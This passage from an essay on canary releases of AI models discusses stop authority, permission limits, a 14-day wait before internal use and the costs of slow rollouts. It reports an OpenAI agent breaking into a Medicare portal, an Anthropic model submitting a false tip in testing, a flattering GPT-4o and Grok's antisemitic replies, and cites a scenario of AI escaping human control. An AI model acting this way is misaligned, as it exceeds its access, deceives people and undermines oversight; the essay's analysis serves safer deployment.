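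Some actions can't be meaningfully undone. Services Australia can fix the security flaw in its portal, but OpenAI's agent has already read the files. The paper says a firm should identify irreversible actions before the canary starts and control them more strictly. Where speed isn't essential, a simple control is to delay the action. If emails are held for ten minutes before they leave the company, a trigger that fires in that time can delete them.

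The paper also calls for a stop condition and explicit authority to stop. Somebody has to know before the canary begins that they may end it without asking anyone else. OpenAI's testers had misgivings about the flattering GPT-4o but had no such authority, and xAI left Grok running for hours after it first saw the antisemitic replies. The paper further advises against letting an agent modify itself during its canary, because the version under observation would no longer be the one that passed the earlier tests.

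The paper's experiments simulate its statistical rule, so they provide no evidence about permission limits. The case for these limits is simply that an agent unable to submit forms can't submit a false tip. That is true only while the limit works, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests are a good reason to check the limit before each run.

### A waiting period before internal use

A canary release often starts with a company's own employees, who at an AI company may use the new model to build the next one. If the model has written training code or graded training data for its successor, rolling back the model does not undo that work.

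In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this as a voluntary first step towards legal speed limits, and proposes a statutory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen. The aim is to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

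The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI escapes human control after six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then postpone the disaster by 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop building such systems, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

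Häggström's arithmetic fairly measures the wait as a delay, but the wait's value as a soak period depends on what Anthropic can discover in 14 days, and recent problems took much longer to find. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false tip and about seven months to find the January incident. A 60-day wait would have been long enough for only the first of these discoveries, and a 90-day wait for the first two. The discoveries took this long mainly because nobody was looking, so 14 days of determined searching could reveal more than 90 days of ordinary use.

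The wait also covers only one kind of internal use. Anthropic can still test a new model during those 14 days, and the false tip came from a test. To prevent similar incidents, the company needs to limit what a model can reach, starting on the model's first day.

### What waiting costs

Keeping the old version is a decision with irreversible effects of its own. Suppose the current model gives 1,000 harmful replies a day, and an update would cut them by 65%, the reduction OpenAI estimated for its GPT-5 update on mental health. In the five-day rollout from Uber's paper, the shares of users still on the old version during the first four days are 99%, 95%, 80% and 50%. These add up to 3.24 full days on the old version. Compared with an immediate release, the staged one therefore allows

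3.24 × 650 ≈ 2,100

more harmful replies, and nobody can take those back either.

That may still be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the update has a serious flaw that would produce 100,000 harmful replies on its first day at full traffic. Releasing it to everyone would cause 5,000 of them on average, compared with 50 if the firm first releases it to 1% of users and stops it after a day. If the chance of such a flaw is only 1%, the slow rollout prevents about 990 harmful replies on average, which is fewer than it causes. This also assumes the firm would recognise the flaw within a day. If none of its measures could reveal the flaw, the slow rollout does just as much harm and prevents very little.

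The Medicare breach shows the harm in waiting to report an incident. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and then give a detailed account, but it now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. During those four weeks, the portal still had a weakness that its owner did not know about and that anyone else could have found. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the full account in September. Australia now plans to require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).
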